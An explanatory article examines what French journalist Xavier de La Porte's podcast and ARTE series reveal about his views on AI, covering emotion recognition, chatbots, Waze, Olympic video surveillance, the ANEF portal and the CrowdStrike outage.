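# Xavier de La Porte's views on artificial intelligence

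## Who Xavier de La Porte is and how his own views can be identified

Xavier de La Porte is a French journalist who has covered digital technology for more than fifteen years, much of that time on public radio. He makes *Le code a changé* ("the code has changed"), a podcast from the national station France Inter about how digital technology affects everyday life. Artificial intelligence is one of its many subjects. He mostly discusses it in conversation with researchers, lawyers and other guests, so identifying his own views requires separating them from theirs.

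### Career

This outline of his career comes from *Xavier de La Porte*, a short biography published by IRCAM, the Paris institute for research in music and sound. He began covering digital subjects at France Culture, the public radio station for ideas and the arts, where he hosted the programme *Place de la toile* (*toile* is French for "web") and wrote columns for the morning show. He then became editor-in-chief of Rue89, a news site founded in 2007 by former journalists of the daily *Libération*. When the biography was written, he worked on the ideas pages of the weekly *L'Obs* and at France Inter, which launched the podcast in 2020.

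The podcast is still running. France Inter named it in the press kit for its 2025–26 season, apparently among the series due to return, and in 2026 the Franco-German broadcaster ARTE presented it as a current programme. His post at *L'Obs* is harder to confirm. IRCAM's biography is undated and uses the name *L'Obs*, which the magazine dropped in 2024 when it went back to *Le Nouvel Obs*. The biography therefore seems to be some years old, and is weak evidence for where he works in late 2026.

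De La Porte is a general journalist with a long-standing beat, and nothing in his career is technical. He is not a specialist in AI himself, and his remarks on it draw their authority from his interviews with a great many people who are.

### The podcast and the video series

*Le code a changé* has passed six million downloads, according to its entry in the Rephonic podcast directory, which reproduces Radio France's descriptions. Waag's *Le code a changé (France Inter)*, a recommendation of the podcast, lists episodes as 15 to 25 minutes long, but four recent ones run from just under 15 minutes to more than 32.

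De La Porte usually interviews one guest at a time, and a long interview can fill several episodes. His conversation with Alexandra Pregent, who researches emotion recognition at Paris-Saclay University, lasted 68 minutes and ran in three parts. They discussed emotion recognition systems first, then the data behind them, and in the last part reversed the opening question.

In such a programme, he picks the subject and the guest, decides what comes first, and asks the questions. He also speaks in voice-over around and between the exchanges, where he introduces the subject or comments on an answer. Of these, the voice-over is the best guide to his own views, because he is addressing the listener directly rather than drawing out a guest. His questions are a poorer guide, since an interviewer may raise an objection that he thinks is wrong but that listeners will have thought of.

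According to the podcast's blurb, as reposted by the French web-hosting association Deuxfleurs, the programme is about how and why all this technology changes anything in our lives, and De La Porte "circles the question with his guests". This fairly describes a programme that proceeds by inquiry and doesn't open with a thesis. But the blurb is promotional copy, apparently the broadcaster's, so it can't replace his own account of his method. It also doesn't show how he weighs curiosity about a technology against criticism of it.

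The video version, also called *Le code a changé*, has a page on ARTE with ten short documentaries of 13 to 19 minutes, five of them new. Only three of the ten descriptions mention AI by name, those for the episodes on machine translation, humans merging with machines, and video surveillance. The other episodes deal with navigation apps, the CrowdStrike software failure, architects' design software, the habit of rating everything with stars, data in sport, conspiracy theories about nanoparticles, and an obsolete pylon in a Belgian field that someone thought was worth five million euros.

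Judging by the list, several episodes start from a small, concrete thing, such as the pylon or the traffic in one town, and use it to explore a larger system. The series treats AI like GPS or star ratings, as one more technology whose effects on people are worth examining. But ARTE wrote these one-line summaries, and a television series is a collective product, so the choice of subjects is only modest evidence of De La Porte's own priorities.

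### What counts as his view

In its description of the machine translation episode, ARTE says, roughly translated, that machine translation was very approximate at first and that artificial intelligence changed everything. Whether that claim can be attributed to De La Porte depends on where it appears and who voices it.

The idea appears in ARTE's **programme description**, the short text a broadcaster publishes with an episode. Such descriptions are reliable about the topic and usually about the guest, but they are unreliable about opinions because they are written to attract an audience, and De La Porte may not have written them. Radio France's listings place the credit "par : Xavier de La Porte" directly before the summary, but the credit is for the episode, and the summaries refer to him in the third person.

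If a translator said it during an interview instead, it would be a **guest's claim**. De La Porte's decision to invite that person shows that he thought the view worth hearing. If he doesn't object to it, his silence could reflect agreement, politeness or a tight edit. The claim is evidence of his own opinion only if he endorses it in his own words.

If he built the episode around the question of whether AI had changed everything, that would be **framing**, which means choosing a subject, question or order that suggests a view without stating it. One instance proves very little. A pattern across many episodes is better evidence, though mainly of what interests or worries him. A journalist who keeps returning to surveillance probably thinks it is important, but that doesn't show what he has concluded about it.

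A sentence counts as an **own statement** only if Xavier de La Porte said it himself in voice-over or wrote it in a signed article. Only own statements can establish his position directly, and even these need to be read in context, because he may be summarising somebody else, joking, or trying out an idea that he drops ten minutes later.

Other people's summaries of the podcast don't count as statements of de La Porte's own views. Waag, for instance, describes the programme's "core insight" as the idea that digital transformation is a social and political process with winners and losers. De La Porte may well agree, but this is Waag's reading of his work, written to explain why the podcast is useful to its own audience.

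### Before 2020

The same distinctions apply to his earlier work. *Place de la toile* was a radio programme with guests, so it presents the same difficulty as the podcast. The morning columns are more promising because he wrote them himself, and he collected columns in a book, *La tête dans la toile* (2016). A judgement on robots or algorithms in one of these columns would normally count as his own.

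His own views are harder to identify in his articles for InternetActu, an online magazine about digital technology. Many of them began as a regular slot on *Place de la toile* in which he presented someone else's article, often from the English-language press. They carry his byline, but much of the argument belongs to the writer he is summarising. A claim about intelligent machines in one of these pieces may therefore be a paraphrase, and only the comments he adds can safely be attributed to him.

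IRCAM's biography lists the posts he held in those years but not his opinions. His views at the time on robots, algorithms or AI must be taken from his columns and cited with their dates. Conversational AI reached a mass public only with ChatGPT in November 2022, so a doubt he expressed about AI in 2014 or 2016 concerned far weaker systems and should not be read as a judgment of today's.

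## What he says AI can do and which claims he doubts

The published descriptions of De La Porte's programmes contain no statement in his own name about whether AI understands people, whether he uses chatbots himself, or whether AI could endanger humanity. This omission is a poor guide to his views, because he talks a good deal on air. One listener complains in an Apple Podcasts review, shown on Rephonic, that he confuses an editorial with an interview, and another objects to his long tirades. His opinions are more likely to be in the recordings, in his articles for *L'Obs*, or in the transcripts of radio programmes published by April, a French free-software association.

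Judging by the descriptions, in the Pregent interview and the ARTE episode on cyborgs he takes up a claim about what machines can do and then asks what happens to the people around them.

### Whether AI understands people

The interview with Alexandra Pregent comes closest to addressing this question. It probably dates from the second half of 2026, because Radio France introduces her as a postdoctoral researcher from Quebec, and she was still finishing her doctorate in philosophy at Leiden in August of that year.

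The first part deals with the systems. In an article on Pregent's early research, Université Laval defines them as meant to detect, recognise or identify the expression of an emotion on a person. The word "expression" matters because an expression can be faked, suppressed or misread.

A typical face-reading system first finds the face in a camera image. A model trained on many labelled photographs then scores the face against a short list of emotions, often the six that the psychologist Paul Ekman considered universal: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Someone then has to decide what the top score means. Other systems analyse voices, body language or physiological signals, according to Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026), and hospitals and security services are already testing some of them.

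Buyers of emotion recognition systems often want to know more than what someone is feeling. In Universiteit Leiden's *AI and emotion recognition* (2025), Pregent says that a human resources department may want to know an applicant's personality type and "trustworthiness", and that a security company may want to flag people before they become aggressive. Even a perfect reading of someone's face wouldn't establish either trustworthiness or future aggression, because the first isn't an emotion and the second is a prediction.

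The second part of the interview is about data, which Radio France calls the raw material of these systems. A photograph doesn't record what the person in it felt, so somebody has to supply the label. Either an actor poses the emotion on request, or annotators choose a word for the picture. A model trained this way learns to predict what annotators would say about a face. If they tend to mistake reserved people for hostile ones, the model will too, and it can still score well on a test whose answers came from the same annotators.

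A job applicant might smile through a video interview because she is nervous. Annotators would have labelled that smile "happy", so the software would label it the same way, as it was trained to do, and the recruiter would wrongly conclude that she is at ease.

Pregent has made similar objections since her master's degree, when she argued that nobody had proved the link between facial expressions and felt emotions, that the systems could produce bias or discrimination, and that their use should be limited and regulated. *Informatique affective* (2021), her master's thesis, examines whether using them is compatible with social justice. It opens with the idea of identifying emotions correctly whatever a person's culture, ethnicity, gender or social class, and whatever the context. Average accuracy can't show that a system does this, because one that misreads 5% of the majority and half of a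 minority making up a tenth of the population would still be right about 90% of the time.

These are her claims. De La Porte gave a whole part to the data, which suggests only that he wanted listeners to know where the machines' judgements come from.

Defenders of emotion recognition can reasonably answer that people also misread faces and voices, and nobody concludes that humans don't understand each other. Software that combined several signals might eventually guess better than a tired recruiter. But a recruiter who is unsure can ask, and can allow for the fact that applicants smile at job interviews. A classifier that sees only the face can't do either. The objection is weaker against conversational AI, which works from what people tell it and can ask follow-up questions. Even a firm view on emotion recognition therefore wouldn't reveal whether De La Porte thinks ChatGPT understands its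 users.

In the third part, according to Radio France's summary, he and Pregent ask whether the real upheaval might be something other than AI's ability to read our emotions. Her doctoral research suggests a possible answer. According to Universiteit Leiden, she sets aside the technology's current shortcomings, asks what would happen if it worked, and argues that a functioning society needs to protect emotional privacy. For example, a man might congratulate a colleague on a promotion he had wanted himself. He hides his disappointment, she may suspect it, and they go on working together. If her glasses displayed his disappointment as a percentage, the congratulations would mean something different, and he might stop offering them.

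If the interview follows her dissertation, the upheaval would be in how people treat one another. Radio France credits both of them with the reversal, but the idea may well be Pregent's, because she had been working on the "what if it works?" question since at least 2025.

A serious objection to arguing this way is that a critic who assumes a doubtful product works, and then warns about its enormous consequences, gives the seller free advertising. The historian Lee Vinsel named this habit "criti-hype" in 2021. The interview partly avoids the problem because listeners hear about the systems and their data before anyone reverses the perspective. The objection is also weaker because some of the effects don't depend on the systems being accurate. Pregent says that organisations take an interest in these systems because they *assume* the results will be meaningful. Similarly, an applicant who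 believes that software is grading her face will control her expression, whether or not the grade means anything.

### What chatbots change in the people who use them

"Cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", dates from 1960, when the scientists Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline used it for humans modified to survive in space. The word still suggests implants and artificial limbs. For the episode "Quel cyborg êtes vous ?" ("Which cyborg are you?"), ARTE first asks whether digital technology is transforming our bodies, then suggests that with AI, humans and machines "perhaps" merge through language. The title implies that the viewer is already a cyborg of some kind, but ARTE presents the idea about language only as a hypothesis.

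The idea that people merge with AI seems doubtful in an ordinary case. A tenant whose heating has failed types two irritated lines into a chatbot, asking for a letter to her landlord. The chatbot produces four courteous paragraphs with a deadline in the last one. She removes a sentence that sounds too grand, changes the date and sends it.

By a well-known philosophical test, the tenant's chatbot is closer to a secretary than to a part of her mind, though nothing indicates that the episode uses this test. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it without checking, and accepted the information before writing it down. The chatbot meets the first two conditions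 because it is on her phone. It meets the third only if she stops reading the letters before she sends them, so the less critically she uses it, the better the cyborg description fits. It fails the fourth because it gave her sentences she had never seen.

But the chatbot's language may have a lasting effect on hers. A month later she writes to her bank without any help and finds herself setting a courteous deadline in the last paragraph. She may also have learned to phrase her requests in the way that gets the best answers. This seems the most defensible version of the claim that people merge with machines through language, and it doesn't require the chatbot to understand anything.

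A sceptic could say this is very old. Letter-writing manuals taught people stock phrases for centuries, and every reader picks up turns of phrase from books. If that makes someone a cyborg, everyone who can read is one, and AI has added nothing.

The French philosopher Anne Alombert offers one possible reply in an essay published by La Vie des idées (2025). She describes digital technologies as a new kind of writing system, industrial and automatic, and connects them with the automation of mental faculties. A manual gave the tenant's grandmother a model letter, but she still had to adapt it to her own landlord and heating. The chatbot does the adapting as well, so the user hands over the work of deciding what to say and in what order, which is a large part of thinking a problem through. Finding out whether people lose that ability or spend the time on something harder would take evidence,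 which the cyborg image doesn't provide.

De La Porte had already approached AI through language in an earlier episode on machine translation. According to Apple TV's English listing of the series, *The Digital World and Us*, he looks at how translation tools work and how they "could change our languages". In both episodes, his interest extends from the quality of the machine's output to its effect on human speech, though two episodes are a small sample.

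As far as is known, Xavier de La Porte has not said whether or how he uses chatbots himself.

### Which predictions he treats as hype

Hype is easiest to identify in claims about things people can already try, and machine translation is the best example in his work. ARTE's French summary of the episode on translation says AI has changed everything. Apple TV's more cautious summary says that people could laugh at Google Translate's results only a few years earlier and that automatic translation is now "closer than ever", which implies it is still some way off. The episode is one of the older ones in the ARTE series, so both summaries describe earlier tools. Since then, general-purpose chatbots have taken over much everyday translation, and they can also explain their choice of words or rewrite the result in another tone.

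The larger predictions are harder to check. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything. Loss of control means people could no longer correct or stop such a system, which some researchers think could end in human extinction. These ideas reached a wide audience in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

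No statement by De La Porte on superintelligence, loss of control or extinction has come to light, either endorsing the warnings or dismissing them as hype. He may have discussed these subjects on the podcast, because Rephonic counts 66 episodes since 2020 and summarizes each in only a sentence or two.

De La Porte's programmes about translation, cameras and navigation apps would fit the view that superintelligence is a distraction from what AI is doing now, but they don't show that he holds it. Alombert takes roughly that position in La Vie des idées. She wants to drop the mythology of the "singularity", the supposed moment when machines overtake humans, and ask how language models are changing people's minds. The cyborg episode is about a similar question, but that doesn't mean he shares her conclusion. Someone can believe both that chatbots are changing how people write and that a later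 system could escape human control. Anyone arguing that the warnings are hype would have to address what future systems are likely to be able to do.

The ARTE episode closest to the subject of catastrophe is about a failure that didn't involve AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. ARTE presents the episode as being about the weaknesses of our systems and our relationship with digital technology. People lost control of something that day because they depended on software that most of them had never heard of. Someone who draws that lesson could fear advanced AI more, as a deeper form of the same dependence, or could decide to worry about badly tested updates first.

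## What he says about AI's social effects and the power of technology companies

De La Porte's programmes deal with power through four subjects: CrowdStrike; the navigation app Waze, whose directions fill a small town with cars; the software that monitored crowds at the Paris Olympics; and the website where foreigners in France apply for residence permits. Only the Olympic software is plainly AI, since it relies on models trained to interpret camera images. The permit website and CrowdStrike's faulty update are conventional software. Waze uses machine learning to predict traffic, but with a cruder forecast it would still send drivers down many of the same streets.

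Some people can avoid these systems more easily than others. A driver can choose not to use Waze, but residents can't avoid the drivers who follow its directions. A foreigner who needs a permit has to deal with the state. The passengers who missed their flights because of the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024 had never chosen to use its software.

### Waze and the town of Lieusaint

Lieusaint lies about 40 km south of Paris, near a busy motorway. Waze estimates traffic from the phones of people driving with the app open. When they slow down on the motorway, the predicted journey time rises, and the app recommends the streets of Lieusaint once they look a few minutes quicker.

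In ARTE's description of the episode, "Comment Waze nous déroute" ("How Waze leads us astray"), the argument starts with the town's mayor, who sees the cars pouring in and has alerted Waze, but nothing changes. The Agility Effect's *Mayor in bid to outsmart Waze to relieve congestion in his town* reports that he then introduced one-way streets and looked at a place in New Jersey that had closed its roads to non-residents. He also put an unneeded set of traffic lights at the edge of town to slow the route so that the app would stop recommending it, though the lights would delay his own residents too.

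The drivers save a few minutes and Waze gains satisfied users, while residents get the noise, the fumes and the danger when crossing the road. Lieusaint is far from the only town affected. The Connexion's *Waze sends thousands of drivers a day through small village in France* reports that the mayor of Camphin-en-Carembault, a northern town of 1,800 people near the A1 motorway, counts up to 14,000 vehicles a day, nearly eight for every inhabitant.

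Even the drivers may gain less than they think. In *Les applications GPS, plus libérales que sociales* (2023), the mathematician Étienne Ghys argues that these apps are more selfish than collaborative, although their users share information. A simple version of a problem the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920 shows why that matters.

Suppose 2,000 drivers an hour want to get past the town. The jammed motorway takes 30 minutes. The road through town takes 10 minutes when it is empty, plus one minute for every 100 cars that use it. If the app always shows each driver the quicker route, drivers keep turning off until the town road is no longer quicker. That happens when all 2,000 drive through town and the trip takes 10 + 20 = 30 minutes, so the town fills with cars and nobody saves any time.

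If only 1,000 had turned off, they would have needed 20 minutes each, and the rest would have been no worse off on the motorway. But the app would have had to tell half its users to take the slower road, and those users might well have switched to a competitor. The calculation also leaves out the residents, for whom the best number would probably be well below 1,000.

The episode's other argument comes from Raphaële Héno of IGN, France's national mapping institute. In ARTE's summary, she says these tools make us see the territory only as optimised routes and may impoverish our relationship with our surroundings. Her concern is for the people who follow the directions, even if they save time, and it is harder to test than the mayor's complaint. Someone who always took the motorway had little relationship with Lieusaint to lose, and an app may give a nervous driver the confidence to go somewhere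 new.

In its shorter blurb for the episode, on the series page, ARTE writes that the traffic reveals "the power of algorithms over our cities". Neither description includes a remark by De La Porte, so the complaint is the mayor's and the point about perception is Héno's.

Waze's defenders stress its cooperation with public authorities and road operators. A company profile published by HUB Institute, a French business network, says the app works with municipalities and transit authorities to reduce congestion. VINCI's *Enhanced traffic information thanks to exchanging data with Waze* describes one such arrangement, in which the motorway operator sends Waze its information on accidents, closures and roadworks and receives users' reports in return. A second article on The Agility Effect, a VINCI publication, proposes managing data jointly to ease tensions with local authorities.

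Better data would help where the app is wrong about a road, but Lieusaint's trouble comes from cases where the app is right and the route through town really is quicker. A stronger defence of the app is that these are public streets, open to people from elsewhere, and the council still makes the rules. If the council lowers the speed limit or closes a road, the app has to take account of that. But the mayor has lost the protection that came from outsiders not knowing the shortcut.

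This defence works better for one town than for a region. If Lieusaint drives the traffic away, some of it will go through the next village, whose mayor can then install his own traffic lights. That is a good reason to settle the matter above the town level, and the member of parliament Caroline Janvier raised the app's "perverse effects" with the transport minister in a written question, *Effets collatéraux du développement de Waze sur le réseau secondaire*.

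### Cameras at the Paris Olympics

The episode "Sous l'œil des algorithmes" ("Under the eye of the algorithms") deals with AI directly. According to ARTE's one-line summary, AI-assisted video surveillance, tested at the Olympics, raises the question of how to balance security and freedoms. The summary doesn't name a guest or answer the question. The title takes the point of view of the people being watched, which is a small hint that de La Porte sympathizes with them, though the production team may have chosen it.

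Article 10 of a May 2023 law authorised the trial. InCyber's *The 2024 Olympics* explains that it allowed algorithms to process camera images until 31 March 2025 to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events. The Olympics prompted the law, but it also covered other events, and the authorisation lasted more than six months after the Paralympics closed.

*What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?*, a guide from the French data protection authority (CNIL), lists eight things the software may look for: a person or vehicle going against the flow of traffic, a person or vehicle in a forbidden area, a crowd surge, a dangerously dense crowd, a person on the ground after a fall, an abandoned object, a weapon, and a fire. When the software finds a match, it alerts an operator, who looks at the picture and decides what to do.

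The practical case for algorithmic video surveillance is that a control room has far more cameras than people to watch them, so most of what an ordinary camera records goes unseen. Sorbonne Université's *Algorithmic video surveillance* says the system's purpose is to monitor a growing number of cameras in public spaces.

That is also what alarms critics. In a video report carried by Tegna, an American broadcasting group, Katia Roux of Amnesty International France says that such technologies "actually enable mass surveillance". With ordinary cameras, nobody usually looks at most of the thousands of people walking through a station. The software analyses all of them, and somebody has to decide in advance which behaviour should trigger an alert. Rules for detecting a person lying on the ground could easily flag someone who sleeps there.

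Roux also fears that facial recognition will one day follow. In the same report, the co-founder of Wintics, the French company that supplied the Olympic system, replies that his technology is different and aims to improve security while protecting private data. He is right about the difference, and the 2023 law ruled out facial recognition. But once a city has the cameras, computers and contracts, adding identification later takes much less money and political effort than starting from nothing.

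The attempts to extend the trial lend her some support, because they show how an exceptional measure can outlast the event that justified it. Laanstra-Corn and Sewell (2024), in *Algorithmic Surveillance Takes the Stage at the Paris Olympics*, reported during the Games that French officials had defended the trial on the ground that exceptional situations require exceptional means. Parliament nevertheless voted for an extension in 2025. The Constitutional Council struck it down because it had too little to do with the bill that contained it, and the government then put a new extension, to the end of 2027, into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. None of this introduced facial recognition.

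The best argument for the software is probably that it could help prevent crowd crushes. In October 2022, 159 people died in a crush in Seoul's Itaewon district, where the danger had built up over hours. A system that estimates how many people are standing in a street could warn the police in time, without identifying anyone or judging what they are doing. The case for the other uses varies. An official committee that evaluated the French trial found that the software was reasonably good at spotting people in forbidden areas but poor at detecting abandoned objects. Where it mostly produces false alarms, the public gives up some privacy for very little security.

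### The website for foreigners

The podcast's episode with the lawyer Joël Werba is also about the state, but the technology is much more ordinary. Foreigners in France use the ANEF portal (Administration numérique pour les étrangers en France) to apply for residence permits and other documents, and critics describe its failures as those of a bad website.

The government had large ambitions for ANEF. Préfecture des Pyrénées-Atlantiques' *L'Administration Numérique pour les Étrangers en France (ANEF)* (2022), a leaflet from one of the state's local offices, dates the project to 2014 and says it should eventually reach 10 million users and 10,000 officials. Another leaflet, Préfecture du Rhône's *Qu'est-ce que l'ANEF ?* (2021), says applicants will need fewer supporting documents for some permits and will be able to follow their file in real time from a single account.

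According to Radio France's summary, reproduced by Rephonic, the platform faces growing criticism, and Werba uses his own experience to illustrate the obstacles. Lawyers mostly meet people whose applications have gone wrong, so he is well placed to describe how the system fails, but his experience is weak evidence of how often it does.

In December 2024 the Défenseur des droits, the independent authority that handles complaints about French public services, published a broader report, *L'Administration numérique pour les étrangers en France (ANEF)*, which blames the move online for "massive" infringements of users' rights. Some officials agree. In *Les dysfonctionnements de l'Anef menacent les droits des étrangers* (2026), a statement for the trade union CFDT, Lydie Nicol says that the platform doesn't work and that its bugs harm officials' working conditions as well as foreigners' rights.

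Suppose a restaurant cook has a permit that runs out on 30 June. She applies to renew it in April, but an error blocks the form and nobody answers her messages. On 1 July she has the same job and still meets the conditions for renewal, but she has no valid document. Her employer, who could be fined for keeping her on, suspends her contract, even though she has broken no rule and no official has decided against her.

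Six associations had this kind of outcome in mind when they called the platform a machine for producing "sans-papiers", people without legal papers. In *Administration numérique pour les étrangers en France (ANEF)* (2025), published by SAF, a lawyers' union and one of the six, they ask the interior ministry to repeal the rules on access to the platform. An official at a counter could at least have seen that the form was broken and given the cook a temporary paper. If the website is the only option, its designers have to foresee every such problem, which they won't manage to do.

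Defenders of ANEF can point out that the in-person counters were bad too. People queued through the night outside some prefectures, and touts sold appointments that should have been free. A working portal would spare applicants a lot of this, and the answer to bugs is to fix them. In June 2022, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that the state could make online applications compulsory, provided that it helped people who had difficulty and offered another route to those who still could not use the site.

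Much of the argument since then has been about whether the state has met its obligations. In January 2026, Nicol announced that the CFDT was joining a new case before the same court. A federation of charities and nine other organisations had brought the case to force the state to correct the platform's failings.

The summary doesn't give de La Porte's opinion of ANEF. The episode approaches the system through a lawyer who has struggled with it, and the summary mentions no official. De La Porte seems to have a lasting interest in the subject, since Waag recommends the podcast partly for its concrete examples of what goes wrong when public services go fully digital.

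### CrowdStrike and dependence on a supplier

In the episode "Le grand méchant bug" ("The big bad bug"), the powerful company is a supplier, CrowdStrike. It sells a security program that runs in the innermost part of Windows, where it can stop an attack early but where a mistake can bring down the whole computer.

The faulty update was a small file meant to help the program recognise new kinds of attack. The file required 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing input, it read memory it wasn't supposed to access, and Windows crashed. Many machines then crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that couldn't start couldn't reliably download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

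The event could support an argument about power. Organisations give a supplier deep access to their machines to get fast protection, and many choose the same supplier, so one error can reach airlines and hospitals on several continents within an hour. This reasoning comes from the event itself. ARTE's summary doesn't include it, so it can't be credited to De La Porte or a guest.

CrowdStrike's defenders reasonably answer that attackers also move fast, and a small hospital can't employ people to study new threats every night. A large supplier can protect the hospital within minutes, but only because it can change thousands of machines at once. Microsoft estimated that the crash hit less than 1% of Windows computers, although a great many people relied on some of them.

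CrowdStrike later began to release such files in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them. This suggests that the worst of the damage came from sending the file to everyone at once, which is much easier to fix than the existence of large suppliers. Customers could have chosen another company, but they couldn't insist on this precaution beforehand.

### AI companies, work and regulation

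A business that builds its customer service on one company's AI model is similarly dependent, because the supplier can change the model, raise the price or withdraw it. De La Porte may have made this comparison on air, but there are no known statements by him about the owners or executives of AI companies, AI's effects on jobs, journalism and schools, the workers who label training data, or what governments should do about any of these issues.

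France Inter devoted a day of programmes to AI on 10 February 2025, as an AI summit opened in Paris. The day was an obvious occasion for de La Porte to discuss AI's social effects and the power of technology companies, but Radio France's press release for it, *IA : il faut qu'on s'parle !* (2025), doesn't name him. Nicolas Demorand and Léa Salamé were to interview Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, and the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel. In the evening Fabienne Sintes had Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, as a guest, and the programme included Albane Thirouard's report on the low-paid workers behind AI in Kenya.

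The release, issued four days beforehand, also listed reports planned throughout the day on AI in education, culture and the environment, but did not include the names of the people who made them. De La Porte could have contributed to one of these reports.
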